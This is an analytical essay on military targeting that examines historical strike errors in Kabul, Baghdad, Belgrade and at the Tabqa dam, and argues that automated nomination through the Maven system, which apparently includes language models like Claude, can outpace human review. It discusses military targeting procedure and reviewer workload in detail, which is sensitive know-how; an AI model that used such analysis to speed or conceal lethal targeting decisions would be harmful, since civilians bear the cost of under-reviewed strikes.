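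Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, but only to someone looking for one. The Air Force withheld his full report at the time, so outsiders could not check how he weighed the evidence.

The analysts had eight hours, more than ten times as long as the staff had for the 2003 strike on Saddam, and they spent that time recording ordinary errands that seemed to fit what they already suspected. Said recommended assigning people to challenge the prevailing interpretation before a strike. Without such a challenge, a longer watch might only have added more errands that looked suspicious.

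### Planned strikes on a shelter and an embassy

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, two American aircraft each dropped a laser-guided bomb on a reinforced building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. Planners had put it on the target list as a military command bunker. Hundreds of civilians were sleeping there, and Iraq said more than 400 died.

American officials cited military radio signals, camouflage and a guarded perimeter as evidence that Iraq was using the building as a command post. They acknowledged that it had been a civilian shelter during Iraq's earlier war with Iran. Whether a command post ever operated there remains disputed. The bombs hit where the planners intended, but the planners had missed the families who came in the evenings to sleep. Someone watching the entrance for a night or two would probably have seen them. According to the US Department of Defense, the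 military significantly restricted air strikes in Baghdad afterwards.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, was a planned strike. It killed three Chinese journalists and wounded about twenty people. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his agency had meant to target the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply office. CIA officers had the right street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers use this kind of method to find their way across country, but it is far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The officers' estimate led them to the embassy, a few hundred metres from the supply office.

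A check of the no-strike databases should have revealed the error. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, and American diplomats had visited it there, but the military and intelligence databases still listed its old address across the river. A search for protected buildings near the aim point therefore did not find the embassy.

Later reviewers missed the error because they compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had created from the same nomination. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the supply office and called colleagues, but his doubts did not reach anyone who stopped the mission. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, several offices had time to examine the target, and none independently checked what stood at the coordinates.

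### Urgent in name

In March 2017 Task Force 9, an American special operations unit, attacked the Tabqa dam, the largest in Syria, which Islamic State fighters held. Philipps, Khan and Schmitt investigated the attack for The New York Times, and the NZ Herald republished their article. The dam was on the no-strike list, and attacking it would normally have required extensive vetting and approval from senior leaders.

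According to two former officials, the task force had been considering how to capture the dam for months and had asked military engineers which weapons it could safely use. The engineers advised against using any bomb or missile on the concrete structures that controlled the water, warning that a flood might kill tens of thousands of people. On 26 March the task force called in a bomber anyway, under a self-defence procedure that was meant for troops in mortal danger and did not require approval from higher command. The record of the request gives the purpose as "terrain denial" and does not mention enemy fire.

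The bomber dropped three 2,000-pound bombs. At least one was designed to penetrate concrete, and that one failed to explode. The strikes knocked out the dam's equipment, and the reservoir rose by about 15 metres. The warring sides agreed to a brief truce so engineers could open the floodgates.

Central Command disputes much of this. Its spokesman said that allied fighters had come under fire and suffered heavy casualties. He said that the bombs struck towers attached to the dam, that commanders had approved limited strikes on those towers in advance, and that the dam had survived, as the command's analysis predicted. Dam workers recalled no heavy fighting that day.

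According to the former officials, calling the strike "self-defence" allowed the unit to avoid review of a target that had stood for decades. A few weeks later, when the military wanted to disable a nearby canal system, the plan had to go through a targeting board, a process one former official called "exhaustively detailed". They said the task force justified most of its strikes in Syria as self-defence, often when no troops were in danger. A similar problem had arisen in Afghanistan, where, according to the US Department of Defense, the NATO-led force redefined "troops in contact" after a 2009 strike near Kunduz so that units could not invoke self-defence inappropriately.

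Bypassing the no-strike list was not in itself a war crime. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022) that the list is a matter of policy, and that the lawfulness of such an attack depends on the ordinary rules about military objectives, proportionality and precautions. But the unit avoided the review in which senior people could have applied those rules with the engineers' warning in front of them.

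### The missing ratio

A fair comparison would need the number of planned and hurried strikes, the civilian deaths from each, and some way to account for differences in the circumstances of the strikes. No public study appears to have all three.

The closest thing to a rate of harm covers only planned operations. In *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, McNeal drew on public documents and field interviews and reported that fewer than 1 percent of planned operations that followed the estimation process caused collateral damage. He gave no comparable figure for unplanned operations, and his figure excludes planned strikes in which staff did not fully follow the process.

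The military's definitions made it hard to compare planned and unplanned strikes in Afghanistan. McNeal noted that from at least June 2009, the military treated all air-to-ground operations there as planned unless troops needed emergency support or a pilot was acting in self-defence. Under that rule, a comparison would mostly be between strikes during a battle and strikes outside one. In Syria, the unplanned category would also include attacks like the one at Tabqa, even though there had been months to prepare for it.

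The death counts are unreliable too. Three workers who had helped to save the Tabqa dam died soon afterwards when an air strike hit their van more than a mile away. Because news reports gave the wrong location, the military searched near the dam, found no matching strike, and dismissed the claim. Shamsi (2022), in *Answers to Questions for the Record of The Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that military investigators rarely visit sites or interview survivors. She is a lawyer for the Ahmadi family and so not a neutral witness, but the military's handling of the van strike supports her point. Undercounting would make McNeal's 1 percent too low, and may distort figures for hurried strikes even more, since units like Task Force 9 did not always report theirs. *Double Standards* (2021) points out that scholars have used the same casualty data from Pakistan to support opposite claims about whether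 stricter rules for drone strikes saved lives.

Policy changes also complicate the comparison. Lewis told PBS NewsHour, in *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, that in late 2016 the military raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept in a strike on the Islamic State. This could increase deaths from both planned and hurried strikes, even if people worked just as carefully.

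The military could probably answer this question better with its own records. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Lewis used classified data from Afghanistan to compare drones with crewed aircraft and found that drones were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties per engagement. Someone with the same access could sort strikes by how long staff had to prepare them, regardless of whether they were labeled deliberate or dynamic, and by whether troops were under fire.

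### Errors of haste and errors of planning

Attackers mistook civilians for enemies in both kinds of strike. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis named misidentification as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and found that it often occurred when troops acting in self-defence read innocent behaviour as hostile. In the planned operations that McNeal examined, failed identification accounted for 70 percent of collateral damage cases, weapon malfunctions for 22 percent, and decisions to accept the harm for 8 percent.

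Haste leads people to act on a fragment of evidence, such as a phone signal or two armed men entering a house, before anyone can connect it with what others know. It also leaves them less time to estimate who else is nearby. Planning is best at removing these errors, and the Afghan figures suggest it often did.

Planning is much less effective at correcting a false belief already in the records. In Belgrade, each review made the target look better established without adding any evidence about the building. Such an error can go uncorrected for years, as one apparently did before the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

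## How does automated nomination change the pace of review?

Automated nomination lets a staff propose targets much faster, but it speeds up only some of the work of reviewing them. If the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each target stay the same, they fall behind. The best-known American example of automated nomination is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that US forces use to combine intelligence, nominate targets and plan strikes.

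### From a signal to a strike order

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with software that recognises objects in images. Palantir later extended the system to many other kinds of data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, in a test that did not go very well, and had made it central to its targeting by 2022. A Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

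*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a description of Maven that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Suppose an enemy radar switches on in a valley. One sensor picks up its signal, a satellite photographs a vehicle there, and an intercepted message mentions an air-defence battery. Maven puts all three on one map, where an operator can mark the site as a target. The software then proposes which friendly unit is best placed to strike it, with which munition and from which direction, and the operator clicks on an option. Stanley said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

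If the Army uses artillery against the radar, a person approves the strike, and Maven then sends the target data and the order to fire directly to the artillery's control system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe this link as already working.

Much of the time automation saves was spent on clerical work. The U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* describes an aviation unit at Al Asad air base in Iraq whose soldiers had been copying their planned flight routes onto the shared map by hand, which added work and more chances for mistakes. The unit set out to import the routes directly.

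Officials and the developer have said publicly that Maven helps identify and rank targets, but they have said much less about how it ranks them or how often people reject its proposals. Outside researchers can't easily find out. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of such software in three countries' wars, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) concede that without privileged access it is hard to establish which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a particular strike.

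### The disputed role of language models

Accounts of what language models do inside Maven come mostly from the press, and they disagree. Klare writes that the military added Anthropic's Claude model in late 2024. In his account, commanders could then ask for lists of a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the combined system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. He gives no source for this description. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested coordinates and ranked targets during the 2026 war with Iran.

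Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for language models. He reports that Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them, while models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for it. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed.

Using a model to summarize reports may be close to using it to nominate targets. If an operator asks a model to read fifty reports and list every missile battery they mention, the summary is also a list of candidate targets. Reviewers may never see a battery that the model leaves out, and a target folder may be created for one that it invents.

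These accounts may already be out of date. The Pentagon barred Anthropic after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models within weeks.

### A list that closes and a list that stays open

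In the air tasking cycle, staffs prepare targets in batches, routinely hundreds per cycle. Target development and nomination take about 24 of the cycle's 72 hours, and the prioritized list closes 36 hours before the day of the strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs had recently been doing most of this work in spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at different commands. These copies become inconsistent. If one command moves a building to the no-strike list while another is working from yesterday's copy, the building may still be bombed.

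A closed list is also slow to change. Adding one target late means moving an aircraft from another mission, then finding it a tanker, an escort and a crew, and each change affects other missions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers watched the commander, General Tommy Franks, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets his staff already knew about.

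A shared database allows a target list that software updates as reports arrive. If the radar in the valley moves, the software updates its location, and if a strike destroys it, the software removes it and moves the next target up. This can make review better as well as faster, because everyone sees a new no-strike entry at once and reviewers don't spend time on targets that no longer exist.

Reviewers never reach the end of a list that is continuously updated. A reviewer might approve the fortieth target at noon, and by one o'clock a new report might change its location or ten unreviewed targets might move above it. Someone has to decide which changes require another review. Reviewing every change adds work even when no new targets appear, but if no changes are reviewed, a target may stay approved despite new evidence that no reviewer has seen.

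American air forces seem to have combined fast automated nomination with a slower planning cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no AI tool that managed the whole air tasking cycle, and an Air Force manual from 2024 still gave the 72-hour timeline. Software can therefore nominate a target in minutes, but the strike may still be days away. Reviewers could use that time to check the target. The two researchers want to shorten the wait, however, and estimate that software could cut the time needed to schedule aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few. Faster scheduling would give commanders more flexibility but remove review time that the old process provided unintentionally.

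### How many targets can a staff review?

A short calculation shows when reviewers fall behind. Let *a* be the number of nominations that arrive per hour, *t* the hours of review that each one needs, and *c* the number of reviewers on duty. The load on the staff is then:

load = a × t / c

The reviewers can keep up on average if the load is below 1, but if it is above 1, a backlog grows for as long as the nominations keep coming.

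Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day, and each takes one reviewer two hours to review. If 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, they have 480 working hours a day, enough for 240 targets. These staffing figures are illustrative, since the real ones do not seem to be public. The nominations require about 4.2 times the hours available, so 760 targets are left over each day, and the backlog reaches 5,320 after a week. To review all 1,000 every day, the reviewers could spend only 28.8 minutes on each.

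A load just under 1 is not comfortable either, because nominations arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook case, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is:

wait = t × load / (1 − load)

With two-hour reviews, the average wait is two hours at a load of 0.5 and 38 hours at a load of 0.95. A larger team can spread surges across more reviewers, which shortens waits, but waits still climb steeply as the load approaches 1. A staff just large enough for an average day will therefore struggle on the first day of an offensive.

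### What a command can do about the excess

One option is to hire more reviewers. Keeping two hours for each of the 1,000 targets would take 84 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 250 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for days off. A large military could afford this, but it conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying the software, which is to reduce the number of people needed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a capable system may lead senior officers to underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements require.

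A command can also let the backlog grow, which does limited harm because targets that won't be struck don't need review. If the force can hit only 340 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers have about 85 minutes for each. But someone must choose the 340 before the review. If the staff simply takes the top of the software's ranking, the reviewers will spend time on targets it ranked too high and never see those it ranked too low. Nominations also become outdated while they wait, so a reviewer who reaches a folder four days later must first check whether its information is still true.

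Shortening the review is the easiest response, because it needs no new staff and no decision about what to leave out. It doesn't always reduce the thought given to each target. Suppose reviewers spend 90 of the 120 minutes finding documents, comparing lists and copying coordinates, and 30 deciding whether the evidence is convincing. If software does the first part instantly, 20 reviewers can clear 960 targets a day and still give each one as much thought as before. But a hurried staff might instead cut every step to a quarter of its length, which would leave seven and a half minutes for thought. Both reviews would take half an hour, so an outsider could not tell them apart by how long they took.

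Writing about ammunition supply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that planners can use the time software saves them either to act sooner or to study their options for longer. People reviewing targets have the same choice. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks American forces have chosen speed. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators' time for reviewing target packages was "exceedingly small". He gave no figure, and he was commenting from a think tank. It is partly a legal question whether a person who approves a target that quickly is exercising judgement at all.

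Finally, a command can automate part of the review. Software could check every nomination against the no-strike list and recent imagery, clear 760, and send the 240 doubtful ones to people, who would still have two hours for each. Something like this already exists on a small scale. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers who notice something odd about a target usually have computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images of it. Running that comparison on every target would help catch problems that reviewers had not noticed.

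But no person looks at the other 760, and software that checks nominations against the database they came from will probably repeat the database's mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that image-recognition programs can also be wrong while reporting high confidence, and worry that officers will stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has done it.

### The pace of the 2026 war with Iran

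On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest campaign in which US forces are known to have used Maven. US Central Command, which ran it, published running totals in successive editions of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure at a briefing on 2 March, in the Department of War's transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

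| Day of the campaign | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| 29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The daily averages are rough because the totals are rounded. Some accounts, including O'Connor's, put the total at 13,000 after one month, but CENTCOM had counted just over 11,000 by then and did not report 13,000 until 6 April, the 38th day.

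The first day's rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours shows how many prepared targets the force could hit at once. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing them, even though it looks like the illustrative staff's worst case. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) relays the Washington Post's view that AI was part of the reason for that number. But Caine said that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against these targets. Albergotti's sources describe a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Twenty reviewers who spent two hours on each of 1,000 targets would finish in 100 hours, or just over four days, so months would have been more than enough.

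Speed could still have mattered in the last check before the strikes. According to Albergotti's experts, reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. Preparing a target years earlier does not help them recheck it. Twenty reviewers with 1,000 targets would have 28.8 minutes for each in 24 hours, or 57.6 minutes in 48. That may be enough to confirm that a missile base is still there, but perhaps not to discover that part of a base has become a school, as had happened in Minab.

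The daily average fell as the campaign went on. If faster nomination had determined the rate, the average might have held steady or risen as staffs gained experience with the software. The force may have begun with a large stock of prepared targets and used up the most accessible ones first, though tired crews and shrinking munitions supplies could also explain the decline.

The mix of targets changed too. Lopez (2026) reports in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* that about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic. That is just under a third, or about 105 a day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a briefing at the end of March that crews had carried out 200 dynamic strikes in a single night (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a force can normally handle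 only a limited number of dynamic targets because it reserves few aircraft for them.

Maven may have helped to raise that limit, but at the same briefing Caine attributed the increase to the weakness of Iran's air defences, which by then allowed American bombers to fly over the country and turn to mobile targets. A pilot already overhead can take a new target with little rescheduling, regardless of how the staff found it.

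Reviewers were probably most pressed for time on the dynamic targets. If the 200 strikes were spread over ten hours, 20 reviewers would have had an hour for each strike, but a missile launcher may not stay in place that long.

By July, after fighting had resumed, the head of Central Command had told his superiors that the list of prepared targets was "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Once such a list runs out, a staff that wants to keep striking at the same rate has to find, develop and review new targets during the war, and the load calculation applies to all of them.

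No official seems to have said how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many came from the old list, or how many people reviewed them. Stanley offered the total as an example of "using AI at scale", but outsiders can't work out the reviewers' workload without those figures.

### How much faster is the software?

The most familiar measurement comes from Georgetown researchers working with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They reported in 2024 that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps could use Maven to do targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had reached that level by 2022, before the military added Claude to the platform.

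At that ratio, a target that took 100 hours of staff time in 2003 would take one hour. The comparison doesn't show what work filled the other 99 hours. The review might be as good as before if staff spent them copying data between systems, but it might be worse if analysts spent some of them debating whether a building was really a headquarters. The comparison also covers only targets for the Army's artillery and missiles, which need less coordination than air strikes. The two dates are nineteen years apart, so some of the gain probably came from better sensors and communications.

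Newer figures are more dramatic but even less informative about review. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI could cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, and that people would always decide what to shoot. He did not name the processes. Albergotti reports that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes.

The most precise recent figure comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, recounts him saying that AI had cut the time it took to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That speedup of several hundred times may well have saved lives, because a crew that learns of a missile battery half an hour late may already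 have flown past it. But the figure measures how quickly a warning reaches a cockpit, not how quickly a target is nominated or reviewed. Mistakes in nomination are also more serious, since a crew that avoids a battery that isn't there only wastes some fuel, while one that bombs it may kill whoever is there instead.

None of these figures measures how long a person spent deciding whether a proposed target matched the description in its folder. The military could probably find out, since software of this kind can log when a user opens a folder and when they approve the target. It does not appear to have published such records.

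## Is a target found by software planned or unanticipated?

Doctrine has no separate type for a target that software finds. Such a target can be scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated, depending on when it reaches a target list and whether anyone has planned a strike on it. Maven's two functions, identifying and ranking targets, can produce different types. Some cases don't fit the definitions neatly.

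### Sites that software ranks or finds

Suppose a radio relay station has been on the joint target list for a year but has never ranked high enough for a strike. Overnight, software connects it to newly intercepted messages and moves it from 400th place to 12th. The station becomes a scheduled target if the staff adds it to the next order while that order is still open, or an unscheduled target if the force strikes it under today's order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define unscheduled targets as listed targets that the current plan left out, and they expect "changes to the target status (priority, access, permissions)" to bring some of them forward. A higher rank is a change in priority, whether an analyst or software produced it.

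The station is already on an approved target list, so by definition it is not an unanticipated target. One could still object, with some force, that the software has in effect proposed a new target that needs a fresh evaluation, because nothing in the old folder explains why the station matters now. If reviewers approved the station as a relay for a ground brigade, and the software now ranks it highly as part of the air defences, no reviewer has examined the claim behind the new rank.

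Suppose the software finds a warehouse that is on no list, while an order several days away is still open. The warehouse can start as an unanticipated target because nobody knew about it, and the Joint Chiefs use that word for targets that are "unknown or not expected to be present". But they add that a staff will sometimes develop and validate such a target for a target list. If the staff lists the warehouse in time for the order, it becomes a planned, scheduled target. The U.S. Air Force applies deliberate targeting whenever there is "sufficient time to include a target in a plan" or an order. NATO calls the software's part of this work "target discovery", which means locating and identifying things of interest so that target development can begin.

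If the software finds the warehouse after the order has gone out, and the strike can't wait, the warehouse is unanticipated. The U.S. Air Force uses dynamic targeting for all targeting decisions after the order is published. The classification is less clear if analysts already have a half-finished folder on the warehouse. The American definitions make it unanticipated even though analysts knew about it, because an unscheduled target must be on an approved list and this one is not. NATO avoids the problem by naming targets in development as a separate group that forces may strike dynamically. The lack of such a group in the American definitions probably mattered little when analysts started only as many folders as they could finish, but software could leave a staff with thousands of half-finished ones.

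### A class of objects approved in advance

A commander may approve strikes on a kind of object before anyone has found one. Suppose analysts know that an enemy brigade has twelve mobile missile launchers. The commander approves strikes on them, the staff keeps two armed aircraft on alert, and software searches drone footage. A launcher that the software then finds is an on-call target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that on-call targets have "actions planned but not for a specific delivery time", and the commander expects to locate them in time to act.

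The staff could instead call the vehicle in the footage unanticipated, because the commander approved a description and nobody has evaluated this particular vehicle. A planned target must be "known to exist", and the staff knows that the twelve launchers exist but not that this vehicle is one of them. The Joint Chiefs let a commander validate a set of targets as time-sensitive, but that only gives the set priority. When a sensor detects something that appears to match a planned target, they still want the staff to validate it before going ahead.

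Whether a target found by software is planned or unanticipated seems to depend on how specific the approval was. If analysts have counted twelve launchers, those launchers are on-call targets, which are a kind of planned target. "Any vehicle that looks like a launcher" is a search criterion, and each match is unanticipated until someone evaluates it. NATO calls such criteria target selection standards, and they cover things like location error, minimum size and time of detection. A civilian vehicle such as a milk tanker could meet all of them. If the software reports forty different vehicles as launchers and the brigade has only twelve, at least twenty-eight of the reports are wrong. A staff that treated every match as on-call would treat all forty vehicles as planned targets.

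### A person listed because of a score

Software can also score people on how closely their behaviour resembles that of known fighters, as an Israeli system has done in Gaza. Suppose a staff lists a man because of his high score and locates him three weeks later. He is an on-call target if the staff has prepared a strike. Otherwise he is an unscheduled target, a type that includes listed targets the staff did not expect to reach during the cycle. In a similar U.S. Air Force example of on-call targeting, crews watch a building that becomes a target only when an important person arrives.

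A critic could answer that the man was never "known to exist" as a target. To be a target, he must perform a function for the adversary, and the score is only an estimate of whether he does. On this view, he remains a candidate until someone establishes his role from other evidence.

The wording favours the first reading, because it depends on whether he is on a list. But locating him does not confirm the score. A phone signal may show that he is the man on the list and is at home, while his role remains as uncertain as it was three weeks earlier. NATO defines positive identification as having two components, function and location, so a crew that applied this definition would need grounds for believing that he was a fighter, as well as knowing where he was.

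### Would validation keep a poorly examined target out of the plan?

In these examples, the relay station with a year-old folder is a dynamic target if the force strikes it today, while the warehouse that nobody had heard of on Monday is a deliberate target if it gets into Thursday's order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that neither category is "indicative of the target to be engaged". The category depends on the planning phase in which a staff identifies the target and acts on it. Rodriguez cites a 2024 edition of their publication for much the same definition of planned targets, so the later edition appears to have kept this test. If software can assemble the warehouse's folder in minutes, a staff can make the warehouse a deliberate target after barely examining it.

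A defender of the doctrine would reply that this can't happen if people follow the rules, because a target must pass vetting and validation before it enters the plan, whatever its label. NATO reserves deliberate targeting for "validated targets", and the U.S. Air Force reserves it for targets that a staff has detected, identified and developed in time. On this view, an unexamined warehouse in the order is a procedural error rather than a deliberate target, and the remedy is to enforce the procedure.

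The reply is right about what staffs are supposed to do, but validation does not make a target deliberate, because operations staff must also validate dynamic targets before anyone engages them. The U.S. Air Force writes that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in timing but is "not different in the substance of the steps". If both kinds of target must pass the same check, only timing distinguishes them.

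The protection also depends on how thorough validation is. Because American vetting is optional and validation seldom questions what a target is, the warehouse could pass without anyone confirming its use. NATO's operations staff, by contrast, must consider "the accuracy and credibility of sources used to develop a target", and its intelligence staff separately check the quality of the intelligence. A validator who did this properly would have to ask what the software's claim was based on. But NATO's definitions set no minimum amount of evidence or time, and the 2021 edition of its doctrine removed references to vetting because NATO considers vetting a national responsibility.

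A staff can break the rules on validation without changing a target's label, and the definitions don't require it to reclassify a scheduled target as dynamic when the review was cursory. For someone outside the staff, the label "deliberate" is evidence of when the target entered the plan and which checks should have taken place.

Official statements about the war with Iran are hard to interpret for this reason. LatestLY reported that General Caine described more than 4,000 of the campaign's targets as dynamic ones that had emerged in real time, so roughly 9,000 others were presumably planned. Caine also described months and years of planning "against this particular target set", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. NATO uses "target set" to mean a broad group of related things, such as a missile force and its depots. If Caine meant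 that, a staff could have planned against the set for years and still added a particular depot the night before the strike.

The figures for dynamic strikes may not all count the same thing. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026) explains Hegseth's 200 "dynamic strikes" as cases where an aircraft already on a mission received a new target in flight. That describes how the strike took place, so the target could have been a launcher that nobody had seen before or an on-call target that planners had prepared for weeks. Caine's description of targets that emerged in real time fits the launcher better.

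### Divisions that abandon their plans

Mark Odom, a retired brigadier general and a senior mentor in the Army's Mission Command Training Program, writes in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* (2023) that American army divisions often fail to carry out their deliberate targeting plans, even in exercises. He reports that in several Warfighter exercises, which test headquarters staffs in simulated wars, divisions "uniformly cast aside their deliberate targeting plan" on the day of execution and searched for targets as they went. He gives no figures, so the claim rests on his judgment as an observer.

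Part of Odom's explanation is that some commanders consider deliberate targeting unachievable and inflexible, and treat the plan as a general method for finding targets dynamically. The plans may also be too vague to carry out. Odom writes that a deliberate plan needs sensors to watch areas of one or two square kilometres at most, but that divisions mark out tens of square kilometres and leave the areas unchanged for the whole 96-hour cycle.

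Others who have studied these staffs also point to poor planning. Rodriguez complains that some divisions' targeting tables omit where the enemy is likely to be, where the shooter will be or what event should trigger the strike. He argues that staffs therefore have to clear airspace and coordinate units at the last moment, and lose important targets while they do so. An article in Small Wars Journal reports that Army trainers have seen division staffs plan their manoeuvres through one process and their long-range strikes through another. A strike plan made this way may not fit the battle the division is fighting. None of these explanations involves AI.

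Odom also blames doctrine for failing to draw a clear line, and lists questions that he thinks the manuals leave open:

- Is a target still deliberate if planners selected it, but a sensor that they had not assigned to it found it and a weapon that they had not assigned to it struck it?
- Is it still deliberate if the sensor has to look more than a kilometre or two from the expected position, or if the staff has to rearrange the airspace?
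- Is an "unanticipated" target one that is missing from the division's list of important targets, or one on that list that appears in an unexpected place?
- Can a deliberate target "decay", meaning that the information about it becomes too old to act on?

He also finds the Army's manual on intelligence collection contradictory. One passage describes a seamless change from planned collection to new tasks. Another calls for more risk management, because such changes cancel collection already approved, and for a stricter approval process, because aircrews and air controllers need to know what else is in the airspace.

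Odom does not discuss the 2018 joint publication, which answers some of his questions. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff classify on-call targets as planned targets, although crews normally strike them through dynamic targeting. The type of target is therefore separate from the procedure for striking it. A selected target can remain a planned target even if a different aircraft finds it and hits it through dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force likewise uses dynamic targeting for scheduled targets whose status changes during the day.

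A listed target is harder to classify when it turns up in an unexpected place, which will happen often with software that tracks moving objects. Suppose a listed launcher leaves the empty valley where planners expected it and parks beside an apartment block. It is still on the list, so staff could reasonably still call it a planned target. But the estimate of civilian harm in its folder applies to the valley, so the label would describe the launcher correctly but give a false impression of how much anyone knew about the strike.

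### Why Odom expects both more dynamic targeting and more planning

Technology has already made dynamic targeting easier for divisions. They once depended on ground radars, forward observers and scouts, which could not quickly turn to a different area. Odom writes that satellites and, to a lesser extent, drones let a division shift its attention tens or even hundreds of kilometres almost instantly. Longer-range weapons have also made distance less of an obstacle. He expects the use of AI in intelligence collection to make dynamic targeting "exponentially easier" and remove its geographical limits.

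But he also expects a war against Russia or China to require more planning, because munitions would be scarce and there would be more potential targets. Planners can choose the best combination of weapon and angle of attack, while a dynamic strike usually has to use whatever is available. That choice matters more when each missile is hard to replace. Forces would also need to combine strikes with non-lethal measures, which generally cannot be ready in time for a dynamic strike.

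Staffing also limits the pace. Dynamic targeting needs analysts who can combine satellite images, intercepted signals and video at once, and Odom says that most divisions can staff only one such team around the clock. One field artillery intelligence officer then processes the targets and can handle only so many an hour. Faster detection would lengthen that officer's queue unless the division added people or automated the work. Odom concludes that deliberate targeting can handle more targets, while dynamic targeting is more likely to hit them because it uses the enemy's actual position rather than a predicted one. He says divisions are stuck in a "targeting halfway house", where they plan deliberately but lack the skill to carry the plan through, then switch to a dynamic process they have not organised themselves to run.

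During Warfighter Exercise 23-04, III Armored Corps held target refinement boards, which updated targets within the 24-hour order so that strikes reflected where the enemy had gone. The U.S. Army article on the experiment reports that senior mentors considered the boards a best practice. This suggests that a staff can keep a plan and still respond to change if someone has time to review the changes.

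### Mobile enemies and better sensors

The prediction that planned targets will become rare predates Maven and does not depend on AI. In a 2012 Naval War College paper, Lieutenant Commander Mitchell McCallister argued that deliberate targets would be "the exception to the rule" in a war at sea, because the enemy's ships would be known but not fixed. In *The Strategic Shift and Dynamic Targeting*, Laird (2020) quoted McCallister and extended the argument to a possible war in the Pacific.

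A ship sailing at 20 knots can travel 1,440 nautical miles (about 2,700 kilometres) in the 72 hours it takes to prepare an air tasking order. Planners can therefore know the ship's name, weapons and weak points but have no useful coordinates to put in the order. Even with better software for writing target folders, someone would still have to find the ship on the day.

Even so, the definitions do not fully support McCallister's conclusion. A ship that is known but not fixed can be an on-call target if planners prepare a strike and expect to find it in time. Mobility makes strikes at a set time rare, but a staff can still study the target beforehand. A war at sea could consist largely of dynamic strikes on ships that analysts had studied for years.

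Better sensors also encourage this shift. Laird, who had spoken with the head of information warfare at the Navy's aviation warfare centre, wrote that data from new aircraft such as the F-35 and the Advanced Hawkeye made dynamic targeting possible across the fleet, though he acknowledged that some of his conclusions were his own extrapolations. If he is right, commanders will strike more targets dynamically because they can now find them in time, whether or not software nominates them. A rising share of dynamic strikes is therefore weak evidence that automation has displaced planning. It could equally mean that the enemy moves more, or that a force can now hit targets that used to escape.

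### What the label changes in practice

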